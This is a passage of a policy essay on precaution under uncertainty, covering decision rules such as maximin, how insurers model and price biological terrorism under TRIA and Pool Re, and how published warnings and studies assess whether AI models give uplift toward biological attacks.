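Gardiner also claimed that his principle fits people's intuitions about clear cases of precaution, such as buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this. It claims that a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

### Using a range of probabilities

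The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), worked out a rule that falls between expected loss, which requires a single probability for each outcome, and maximin, which requires none. It applies when someone has several probabilities for the same outcome. They began with two urns, each containing 100 balls that are red or black. The first has 50 of each, and nobody knows the mixture in the second. Offered $100 for guessing the colour of a ball, many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to guess. No single probability explains this, because someone who thinks red is less likely than black in the second urn should prefer that urn when betting on black.

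The explanation that Gilboa and Schmeidler adopted is that such a person considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by the worst of them. If the second urn could contain any mixture, the worst expected winnings from a bet on it are $0, compared with $50 for the first urn. In general, the value of an option f is

min E_P[u(f)], taken over every P in C

where C is the set of probabilities the person takes seriously, u measures how good each outcome is, and E_P is the average if P is correct. The person chooses the option with the highest value.

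Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she follows this rule. One condition is *uncertainty aversion*. If she finds two uncertain options equally good, she must find a mixture of them at least as good as either, because one part may do well when the other does badly.

For example, a $1 billion programme that halves the risk of a $1 trillion attack breaks even if the attack would otherwise have a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year.

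| Annual probabilities taken seriously | Worst expected loss without the programme | Worst expected loss with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent only | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Refuse |
| 0.01 to 0.1 percent | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Refuse |
| 0.01 to 1 percent | $10 billion | $6 billion | Fund |
| 0 to 100 percent | $1 trillion | $501 billion | Fund |

The rule is the same as minimising expected loss when the range contains a single probability, and the same as maximin when it runs from 0 to 100 percent. For ranges in between, it amounts to using the highest probability, at least for a defence that is worth more when an attack is likelier. An official who takes probabilities from 0.01 to 1 percent seriously would fund the programme, but would refuse it if both figures were a hundred times lower, so the rule passes the test that maximin fails. But the proof doesn't establish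 which probabilities a government should take seriously, and an official who wants the programme can justify it by raising the top of the range.

An expert who put the probability at 0.01 percent, the bottom of the range, would oppose the programme, while one who put it at 1 percent, the top, would support it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" only if every probability in the set favours it, and "subjectively rational" if it has the better worst case. By those definitions, the official's decision to fund the programme is only subjectively rational.

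*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) proposes another middle position, which gives worst cases more attention but not all of it. The paper bases this position on people's wish to avoid risk, not on their dislike of unknown probabilities.

### When every option has a worst case

Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation, inaction and everything in between may cause serious harm. Suppose officials hear a rumour that somebody has released dangerous bacteria at an airport. If they do nothing, thousands of passengers may die. If they give all the passengers antibiotics, a few may die of allergic reactions and resistant bacteria may spread. If they quarantine the city, some people may be unable to reach a hospital. If officials must show that their choice is safe, they cannot choose any of these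 options, which is why Sunstein called the principle paralysing.

He thought that people don't feel paralysed because they notice only some of the dangers. A deliberate epidemic is vivid, while deaths from the response are scattered and undramatic. The principle then seems to give clear advice, but that advice depends on which danger has caught people's attention.

The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle by requiring that any version of it be consistent, so that it never forbids the remedy it recommends. One first sets a safety target, then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. At the airport, the target might be no more than 100 deaths. If every conceivable harm counts, no response meets the target. If a harm counts only when there is good evidence for it, a positive laboratory test would justify the antibiotics, provided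 that past experience showed the drugs would kill far fewer than 100 people. Steel would then choose the cheapest of the measures that meet the target. This keeps the principle from ruling out every response, but it requires judging how good the evidence is for each harm, which people who appeal to possibility alone would rather not do.

Sunstein defended a narrower principle. He wanted regulators to consider catastrophic outcomes even if they are very unlikely, and he thought maximin could be reasonable when the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them. Officials would still have to consider what a precaution costs and what dangers it creates. For irreversible harm, he thought society should be willing to pay extra to keep its options open while it learns more. These principles could justify a larger stockpile of medicines than the expected loss alone would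 support, but they would not justify a war unless officials had first considered how many people it might kill.

### Precaution against terrorism

Stern and Wiener observe that the political left tends to favour precaution about the environment and oppose it in national security, while the right does the reverse. They quote President Bush, who said in 2002, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long", yet whose head of regulatory policy called the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn". They also cite Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, who said in 2002 that someone who smells smoke doesn't wait for the house to burn down. Stern and Wiener think both sides should judge each precaution by its consequences.

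The planners of the Iraq war should have considered what Stern and Wiener call *countervailing risks*, the new dangers that a response creates while reducing the original one. After the invasion, Iraqi officials reported the theft of 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed. Biological materials may have disappeared too, and Iraqi weapons scientists who had lost their jobs might have taken their skills to terrorists. If Saddam had really had the biological weapons that were supposed to justify the invasion, the danger would have been greater, and the invasion could have put one into terrorists' hands. Even a planner who used maximin would have had to include that outcome, and might then have decided against the war.

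Stern and Wiener also expect precautionary measures against terrorism to be larger and more expensive than other precautionary measures. They measure precaution by how early and how stringently a government acts. A government that acts early usually knows less about where the danger lies, so it may have to act against more people or places. The Iraq war cost much more than some of its supporters expected. One analysis published in 2003 predicted about $125 billion in spending and 35,000 deaths over 30 years. Another, published two years later, had already counted $268 billion and 32,000 deaths.

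Stern and Wiener's alternative is to compare all the effects of a measure before adopting it. A measure is worth taking if the reduction in the original risk, plus any side benefits, exceeds its cost plus any risks it creates or increases. This test can justify drastic action against an uncertain threat, but it rules out any response that would do more harm than good, even to a certain threat. Stern and Wiener want a White House office to review counter-terrorism measures this way, as one already does for environmental regulations, and to have the power to send back badly analysed proposals.

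Supporters of preventive war will object that such reviews take too long. Stern and Wiener answer that analysts can study likely situations in advance, and that the American and British governments spent months on diplomacy before invading Iraq, which left plenty of time for a review. A more serious difficulty is that a White House office would struggle to restrain a president who had already decided on war.

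### Harm that cannot be undone

Precautionists can reasonably reply that some mistakes are harder to correct than others. A government that wrongly delays a new laboratory technique can allow it next year, but it can't recall a contagious disease that has escaped. Persson (2016) lists circumstances that call for extra precaution, including when missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm.

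The reply doesn't require anyone to ignore probability. Suppose the technique would be worth $1 billion a year for ten years but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will cause an outbreak costing $50 billion in the first year, and the government will then ban it. A one-year study would reveal the danger beforehand. The average results, ignoring the cost of the study, are as follows.

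| Policy | If the outbreak costs $50 billion | If the harm can be undone for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the technique for ever | 0 | 0 |
| Allow it now | $4.1 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Wait for the study | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion |

If the harm can be undone easily, the government should allow the technique at once and correct any mistake. If it can't, the government should wait, although allowing the technique now is better than banning it for ever. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of danger is above 2 percent, so the conclusion would change if the danger turned out to be a hundred times less likely.

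The argument depends on learning something during the delay and on being able to reverse the precaution. AI developers who switch on extra safeguards while their tests are inconclusive can appeal to it, because they can later switch them off. It is much weaker as a defence of the Iraq war. Kenneth Pollack, whom Stern and Wiener quote, argued that the choice was between war now, at a significant cost, and war later, when the costs might be "unimaginable". But war is irreversible, and the inspectors were still learning more about Iraq's weapons when it began.

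Delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose the technique would also produce, in its first year, a treatment that saves 1,000 people who would otherwise die that year. At $10 million a life, that adds $10 billion to the value of allowing it at once, raising the average result from $4.1 billion to $14.1 billion. The government should then allow the technique now, despite the 10 percent chance of an irreversible outbreak.

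## How insurers price biological terrorism

An insurer can refuse to cover biological terrorism, but if it sells cover it has to set a price. That commits it to at least a rough view of the probability of an attack, which a government doesn't need in order to take precautions. If the price is too low, the insurer will pay out more than it collects, and if it is too high, a competitor will take its customers. Insurers' decisions are therefore a useful test of whether anybody can estimate the probability of biological terrorism.

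### Inside a catastrophe model

Insurers price hurricane and earthquake risk with catastrophe models that specialist firms build and sell. After the September 11 attacks, RMS (now part of Moody's) and AIR Worldwide (now part of Verisk) adapted their models to terrorism. The American Academy of Actuaries (2006), a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, described such models in a letter to a presidential working group, written with technical help from AIR. The models work in four steps.

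1. The modellers draw up an event set, a large catalogue of possible attacks. Each one combines a weapon with a target of a kind that terrorist groups have said they want to hit.
2. For each attack, they estimate the damage to every building and the injuries to the people inside, given how far away the building is and how it is constructed.
3. They convert the damage into claims, using the insurer's records of which buildings and people it covers and for how much.
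4. They give each attack a frequency, the chance that it happens in a given year.

Suppose an insurer's catalogue contains only three attacks. (The figures are invented.)

| Attack | Annual chance | Insurer's loss | Chance of losing at least this much in a year | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease released across a city | 0.1 percent | $20 billion | 0.1 percent | $20 million |
| Disease released in an office tower | 0.4 percent | $2 billion | 0.5 percent | $8 million |
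| Truck bomb | 1.5 percent | $400 million | 2 percent | $6 million |

The *exceedance curve* plots the fourth column against the third. It gives the chance that the insurer will lose at least a given amount in a year. The *probable maximum loss* is the loss on the curve at the probability the insurer chooses to plan for. If it plans for a 1 in 250 chance, its probable maximum loss is $2 billion, because it has a 0.5 percent chance of losing at least that much and only a 0.1 percent chance of losing at least $20 billion. The name is misleading, since the insurer could still lose $20 billion.

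The last column adds up to $34 million, the insurer's expected loss for the year. Its premiums have to cover that loss, its expenses, and a return for the investors who provide its capital.

Suppose two experts disagree about how likely the attack on the city is. If one puts the chance at 0.01 percent a year, the expected loss falls to $16 million and the probable maximum loss stays at $2 billion. If the other puts it at 0.5 percent, the expected loss rises to $114 million and the probable maximum loss to $20 billion. Their expected losses differ sevenfold even if they agree on what the attack would do.

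### Where the frequencies come from

Modellers of natural disasters have data on thousands of tornadoes and hundreds of hurricanes, but the American Academy of Actuaries wrote that there is only one observation of catastrophic terrorism in the United States. Because the data were so limited, AIR asked former intelligence, police and military officials for estimates, using a method in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. RMS also used game theory. Its modellers assumed that terrorists prefer targets that are both valuable to them and easy to hit, so a government that protects its most famous buildings shifts some of the risk to less protected ones.

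Game theory can help modelers divide attacks among targets, but they still rely on expert judgement to estimate the number of attacks. The experts had to work from public sources because the government keeps its intelligence secret. In their letter, the actuaries called the probabilities "somewhat judgmental" and a key source of uncertainty. This admission is credible partly because AIR, which sold such models, helped prepare the letter.

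The actuaries were more confident about severity. Engineers have studied weapons for decades, and the actuaries thought modellers understood the remaining uncertainty well. This is more plausible for bombs than for diseases, because DHS's epidemic models lacked some necessary data.

A model can be good enough to compare the risk in different places even if its estimate of attack frequency is poor. If its expected loss is ten times higher in one city than in another, that ratio stays the same when the experts have overestimated the number of attacks by a factor of five everywhere. For this reason, the actuaries thought the models' estimates of relative risk were credible. In 2005 Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND ran the RMS model under three assumptions about the level of threat, to see how the government might divide security money among cities. They found that population weighted by density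 was a better simple guide to a city's modelled risk than population alone. But relative estimates don't show how much the government should spend in total, and they would be wrong if the experts had misjudged which cities terrorists prefer.

Insurers nevertheless used the absolute figures. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies insurers with suggested rates, based its terrorism rates in most states on average annual losses from a model. Some state regulators rejected the rates insurers proposed and approved only lower ones. A low terrorism premium may therefore reflect a regulator's wish to keep insurance affordable as much as anyone's view of the danger.

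### A $778 billion attack

With AIR's help, the actuaries estimated the insured losses from three attacks in each of four cities. The attacks were a large "CNBR" (chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological) attack, a medium one, and a truck bomb. Their estimates, in billions of dollars, were as follows.

| Attack | New York | Washington | San Francisco | Des Moines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNBR | 778 | 197 | 171 | 42 |
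| Medium CNBR | 447 | 106 | 92 | 27 |
| Truck bomb | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The letter does not specify which kind of weapon the two CNBR attacks involve, so the $778 billion can't be taken as the cost of a biological attack. Workers' compensation, which American employers buy to cover injuries and deaths at work, makes up $484 billion of the New York total. Life insurance that people get through their employers adds $82 billion, and commercial property $158 billion. An epidemic harms people more than buildings, so the share for workers and their families might well be larger in a biological attack. Contaminated buildings could still be expensive. Michael McCarter, who chaired the group that made the estimates, told insurance regulators that a biological or radioactive attack "could make rehabilitation difficult or impossible", according to a Reuters report in The Royal Gazette.

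The actuaries described the New York attack as "not a worst case – simply a very bad case". Excluding life insurance, it would cost insurers $696 billion. At the time, American property and casualty insurers together had $414 billion of capital beyond what they expected to pay in claims. Only some of them would have had customers in New York, so much of that capital would not have been available.

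The letter doesn't give a frequency for these attacks, but its loss comparison implies a rough upper limit. The actuaries wrote that attacks causing many hundreds of billions of dollars in losses were "hundreds of times more severe than the modeled average annual loss". If such an attack would cost 200 times the average annual loss, its modeled probability can't be more than 1 in 200 a year, because at that frequency it would account for the entire average by itself. Truck bombs and smaller attacks must account for some of the average, so the modeled probability was below 0.5 percent. The median expert in Lugar's survey gave a much higher figure, about 2 percent a year, for a more vaguely defined "major" biological attack.

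### Limits that need no probability

The actuaries wrote that the existence of these scenarios "demands that risk management be applied in case such events occur". Their reasoning resembles Cheney's because it starts from what could happen. But they had in mind limiting how much any one insurer could lose, which costs far less than a war.

An insurer can limit its losses from an attack by drawing a circle around a likely target and adding up what it would owe if everyone inside died. Suppose it has $2 billion of capital and will risk no more than a tenth of it in one place. If each worker's death would cost it $500,000, it can insure 400 workers inside the circle. It needs to know its capital, the size of the benefit and where people work, but not how likely an attack is, so it could keep the same limit even if it learned that attacks were a hundred times less likely.

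This is a worst-case rule, and it comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for using maximin. Nobody can give the insurer a reliable probability. The insurer gives up only the profit on some policies, and it avoids bankruptcy by accepting a loss it can survive. Likelihood does affect which targets the insurer draws circles around. An insurer that thought AI had made biological attacks more likely would have a reason to raise its premiums but not necessarily to change its limits.

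The circles work less well for disease than for bombs because they assume that everyone inside is killed and nobody outside is hurt, whereas people can carry a contagious disease to any city where the insurer has customers. The more sophisticated alternative is to simulate a specified attack and limit the modelled loss. This still does not require an estimate of how often attacks occur, but it requires a credible epidemic model.

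These limits leave some workers with less cover or none. In a 2005 survey that the actuaries cited, about a third of responding life insurers had restricted cover for some groups of employees because of where they worked. Some insurers also restricted or declined cover for police officers and firefighters, who would be among the first to respond to an attack. Each insurer may be acting prudently, but if they all do the same, an employer in a city centre may be unable to buy a policy.

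### Who would pay for a biological attack

American property policies often exclude biological and chemical contamination, whoever causes it. Whether an exclusion applies depends on its wording and the facts of the attack. An attacker's use of AI would normally make no difference. Workers' compensation generally has no such exclusion, because state laws require it to cover injuries at work from any cause. An insurer that wants to avoid paying for workers killed by a biological attack therefore has to sell less workers' compensation.

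After September 11, companies that sell insurance to insurers almost completely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). The act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, which the businesses can decline, and commits the Treasury to paying part of the losses, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). This cover follows the terms of the underlying policy, so an insurer whose property policies exclude contamination from any source doesn't have to cover contamination by terrorists.

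The Treasury pays only if its secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and total insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance TRIA covers. Above that, the Treasury pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in claims would pay a $200 million deductible and $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the Treasury would pay $400 million.

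TRIA also caps the combined payments of insurers and the government at $100 billion a year. In the large New York scenario, claims for commercial property, workers' compensation and general liability come to about $656 billion. If claimants shared the $100 billion in proportion to their claims, each would receive about 15 cents on the dollar. Injured workers would still be entitled to full benefits under state law, so someone would have to decide who paid the rest. TRIA is generous for an attack like a truck bomb but would cover only a fraction of the losses from the largest attacks the actuaries modelled.

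No attack has ever triggered the programme. The Treasury never certified even the Boston Marathon bombing under TRIA.

The act expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 (Real Estate Roundtable, 2026, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The bills differ on "key thresholds" (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so at the end of September the two chambers still had to agree on one text. Insurers want them to agree before the end of the year.

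The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, a proposed amendment would have raised the $200 million trigger as well. These thresholds matter mainly for small attacks, because an attack that killed thousands of people would pass any of them.

Preparations for an earlier planned expiry suggest what insurers would do without the act. Before TRIA was due to lapse at the end of 2005, the Insurance Services Office drafted clauses that would take effect if it did. One version excluded chemical, nuclear, biological and radiological attacks of any size, but excluded attacks with conventional weapons only if they caused more than $25 million in losses. Of 54 jurisdictions, 51 approved the clauses.

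Britain has gone further in covering contamination. After the IRA bombed the Baltic Exchange in London in 1992, insurers could no longer pass on the risk of terrorism, so in 1993 they and the government set up a fund called Pool Re. Insurers pay premiums into the fund and draw on it after an attack on commercial property. If the money runs out, the Treasury has promised to lend the fund whatever it needs. Pool Re has covered biological contamination since 2003, so the British government has accepted an open-ended risk that American insurers avoid and that Congress capped.

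### What a refusal to insure means

Insurers can have good reasons to refuse a risk that they think is tiny, so a refusal to cover biological attack does not show that they expect one. They also exclude radioactive contamination from ordinary property policies, although reactor accidents that contaminate a neighbourhood are very rare.

One reason is that all the claims would arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 workers for $1 million each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year. If the deaths are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and will hardly ever pay more than $20 million. If the only danger is an attack that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer will pay either nothing or $10 billion.

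An insurer also has to hold enough capital to pay claims, and capital is expensive. Suppose a hypothetical attack on a city would cost its insurer $20 billion, and the insurer believes it has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting $20 billion at risk, the insurer has to charge another $1 billion a year. A customer who mistook the price for the expected loss would think the attack had about a 5 percent chance of happening each year. Few customers would pay so much, so the insurer might as well not offer the cover.

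When the probability of an attack is uncertain, investors who can't check a model will want a larger return or stay away. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if a specified disaster happens and earn a high rate of interest if it doesn't. The American Academy of Actuaries knew of no such bond that covered only terrorism, and the agencies that rate bonds would not rely on the terrorism models. But investors will sometimes bet on an uncertain probability if their loss has a firm limit. Pool Re finally sold a terrorism bond in 2019, for £75 million. Its buyers had to accept somebody's estimate of the frequency of attacks, but they could not lose more than they had invested.

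Insurers who were sure that a biological attack would never happen would sell cover against it, since they would keep every premium. A refusal is therefore some evidence that they aren't close to certain of this, but it doesn't show whether the annual chance is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

The market's behaviour in 2001 is further evidence that prices are a poor guide to the danger. Before September 11, many policies covered losses from chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism because insurers had hardly thought about it. Within months, the companies that insure insurers had almost stopped covering these losses. The probability of a biological attack can hardly have risen enough in that time to explain the change. Insurers had learned how large a single loss could be, and that they did not know how to estimate how often one would occur.

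Low prices are not reliable evidence of low risk either. Life insurance through employers can't exclude terrorism, yet its average price fell from $4.18 for every $1,000 of cover in 2001 to $3.49 in 2003. Actuaries could not separate the effect of terrorism on the price from other influences, such as changes in the kinds of policies people bought. But they thought insurers were reluctant to raise premiums because of one attack, since employers might drop the cover or take their other business elsewhere.

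## What warnings about AI and biological weapons claim

The best-known warnings that AI could help people carry out a biological attack mostly give no estimate of how likely such an attack is. They describe what AI will enable people to do, but not how many people would do it.

### Six warnings

In November 2022, before chatbots became the main worry, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that "within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled individuals" would have access to the information they needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. For *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), Esvelt and his colleagues asked students with no scientific training to find out whether a chatbot would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. After an hour of answers,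 the researchers concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" as soon as somebody credibly identifies such agents.

Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might supply all the knowledge a non-expert lacked to carry out a biological attack (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England about the potential for catastrophic harm from AI, including in biotechnology. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

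| Warning | Claim | Date | Probability | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esvelt, 2022 | Tens of thousands of people could each cause a pandemic | Within a decade | None | Delay misuse, detect outbreaks and prevent infections |
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible | None | None | Test models before release and screen orders for DNA |
| Amodei, 2023 | AI may fill every gap in a non-expert's knowledge | Two to three years | "Substantial risk" | Secure chips and models, require safety tests, and fund research on testing |
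| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | AI could cause catastrophic harm | None | None | Joint research and policies based on risk |
| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Open-weight models could assist in creating pathogens | None | None | Release such models only after evidence that the risks are under control |
| Amodei, 2026 | If killing millions becomes easy, somebody will eventually do it | "A few years" | "Serious risk" | Safeguards in models, transparency laws, then narrower laws, and better defences |

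Nobody in the table gives a numerical probability of an attack or predicts one by a fixed date. The time frames that Esvelt and Amodei gave in 2022 and 2023 are for people gaining the ability to attack, which they might never use.

The Bletchley declaration is an argument from possibility, and it would be just as true if an attack were a hundred times less likely. Soice and colleagues make an undated prediction about access. Özcan and colleagues want the developer to show that a release is safe, as strong precaution requires. Amodei's essay combines several kinds of argument. He cites measurements, but he also discusses "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing life might be unable to break down. Here he ranks dangers by consequence, admitting that they might seem unlikely but saying that they deserve attention because "the magnitude of the consequences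 is so large".

Other warnings are even vaguer, and nobody could score them as right or wrong. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that AI tools "may soon" help non-state groups obtain biological agents faster. *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Doomsday Clock statement, called the potential for AI to help individuals misuse biology "far more apparent" than six months earlier. The head of MI5 said in October 2026 that AI could change the threat.

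### "Sooner or later"

Amodei comes closest to "not if but when" in his 2026 essay. He worries that a large number of people may want to kill on a huge scale, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts, notes that some specialists regard biological weapons as "an inevitability", while others see significant barriers to developing them.

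Amodei argues that AI could lead to more attackers. People who could release a plague today usually have a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, so very few of them want to. AI could give their ability to a "disturbed loner" who lacks their discipline. One objection is that many terrorists are well educated. Amodei replies that when an attack requires great skill, only skilled people succeed at it, so the record of successful attackers is weak evidence of how many unskilled people would try if they could.

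Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent people may not choose disease, even with AI's help. An attacker might infect himself, couldn't easily select his victims, and would need months of patience. Murderers also copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings later replaced it, with no new technology to explain the change. Amodei still calls this "very flimsy protection", because ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will prepare for a long time, and a motive, however rare, "only has to materialize once".

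The risk depends heavily on how rare the motive to attack is. If AI gave a million people the ability to start an epidemic, and each had a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so in a given year, the annual hazard would be about 1 percent. If each had a 1 in 10 billion chance, the hazard would be 0.01 percent and the average wait would be 10,000 years. No survey could distinguish between probabilities this small. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. He thinks the serious risk builds up "across millions of people and a few years of time", which is a claim about the annual hazard, but he gives no figure for it.

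### What Amodei predicted for 2025 and 2026

Amodei's 2023 testimony is the only warning in the table whose deadline has passed. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. AI systems at the time could fill in some of the steps in making bioweapons, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all of them, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

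In his testimony, Amodei extrapolated from three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these come to growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between 32 and 8,000 times over the two to three years of his forecast. But the testimony has no formula for turning more computing into more skill in biology, which was the most important step. Senators had to trust Amodei's judgement on it, because he described his biology results only in broad terms, citing their sensitivity.

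His claim also lost its condition about guardrails as it spread. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken version that goes from "all the missing pieces" to "enabling many more actors" to carry out attacks, without mentioning guardrails in between. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reports that he feared this could happen "in as little as two years", which a reader would have taken as a prediction of weapons by 2025.

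The period he named ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Researchers could in principle check his central claim, that AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps, by testing models without their safeguards. His estimate of a "substantial risk" is much harder to check. If he meant 20 percent, he thought there was an 80 percent chance that AI would not gain this ability. The condition about guardrails was partly met, since Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and some other companies adopted similar ones.

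Six months before the period ended, Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models might already be giving substantial uplift in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He thought that without safeguards they were "likely now approaching the point" of helping someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of producing a weapon. This is less than he had warned of, because a model could triple someone's chances without filling in every gap, and "approaching" the point means that models had not yet reached it.

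This account comes from Amodei himself and relies on his company's tests. Independent studies support the direction of his forecast. Novices with AI did far better on Zhang and colleagues' computer problems, but in the 2026 laboratory trial they did not complete significantly more tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what models could do a year later. On the public evidence, Amodei was right that AI would become much more useful to novices by about 2025, but nobody has shown that it could take a novice through every step. By January 2026, he knew of violent attackers who had used chatbots, but of none who had used them for a biological attack. That doesn't count against his testimony, because he never predicted an attack in it.

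### From knowledge to deaths

Many of these warnings share a chain of reasoning, which its authors seldom write out in full.

1. AI models know more biology than they used to. Researchers have measured this. On the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Federation of American Scientists, models match or exceed scientists with doctorates in some respects.
2. Novices can therefore do more. Researchers have measured this in part, with large gains on computer tasks and much smaller ones in the laboratory.
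3. Attacks therefore become more likely. This is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many people would try or how often they would fail.
4. The expected death toll therefore rises. This is also an assumption, and it holds only if defences don't improve as fast as the attackers do. Amodei doubts that they will, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment take organisation.

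Even an exact figure for uplift might not settle a decision. If AI triples an attacker's chance of success, the higher of Amodei's figures, and the number of attempts stays the same, the annual hazard also triples. The hypothetical $1 billion programme that halves the risk of a $1 trillion attack breaks even at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. If the hazard was 0.01 percent before AI, it is now 0.03 percent and the programme is still not worth its cost. If it was 0.5 percent, the programme was already worthwhile. Tripling the hazard changes the decision only if the earlier figure was between about 0.07 and 0.2 percent, and nobody knows whether it was. If AI also led ten times as many people to try, the hazard would rise thirtyfold, and the decision would depend on the increase in attempts, which no laboratory trial can measure.

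### Weak evidence

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research and found little evidence. Four studies had tested whether chatbots help people plan an attack. Soice and colleagues studied students but did not compare them with people using only the internet. RAND randomly assigned 45 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their plans. OpenAI found none either among 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" without saying how many people took part. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies that included an internet-only comparison.

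Peppin and colleagues also objected that knowledge is only an early step towards an attack, which requires materials, equipment and practical skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. One of their sources is Esvelt, who treats a similar number as cause for alarm. The risk depends on how likely each person is to attack. If each of the 30,000 had a 1 in a million chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of an attack that year would be about 3 percent. At 1 in 100 million each, it would be about 0.03 percent.

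Peppin and colleagues also examined specialised biological tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They thought these tools posed limited risk at present, because using them takes expertise and the data to train them are scarce and expensive. But they wanted researchers to focus on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and added that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models, so they had a commercial interest in the question, as Amodei does.

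Their review is a strong case against anyone who claimed in 2024 that science had shown chatbots to be dangerous, but it does little to show that they are safe, because an experiment with 45 people working in teams will detect only a large difference. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024) nevertheless took the early studies to mean that experts had changed their minds and that regulation would be premature. The think tank was also judging the wrong models. Amodei had told the Senate that the systems of 2023 were unreliable, and his prediction concerned those of 2025 and 2026, so tests of GPT-4 could not refute it.

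Amodei also disputes the comparison with the internet, saying that Google never held all the necessary information and that by the end of 2023 chatbots clearly offered more than Google for some steps. That can be true even if the plans that RAND scored were no better overall. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between asking a question and "probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

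### Apathy and hyperbole

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, eight months after its Doomsday Clock statement, that headlines about chatbots and viruses had given the impression that any malicious person could now have a sophisticated biological weapon. They argue that biological attacks have always been extremely rare and that non-state groups have managed only basic ones. Living organisms change and behave unpredictably, so a weapon maker has to learn by trial and error, and the skill this takes is a greater barrier than obtaining the material. If making sophisticated weapons were easy, they argue, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

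They wanted experts to "avoid apathy and hyperbole" and feared that a fixation on AI would distract from other dangers. They proposed a structured assessment, perhaps by scientific advisers to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

The history is good evidence that the barrier was high, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will lower it. Amodei fears that a chatbot could act like technical support for weeks or months, helping somebody through the trial and error that defeated earlier groups. Lentzos and colleagues also forecast that AI "in its current configurations" was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. They gave no probability or firm deadline, and because the forecast covers only "current configurations", a more dangerous later model would not prove it wrong.

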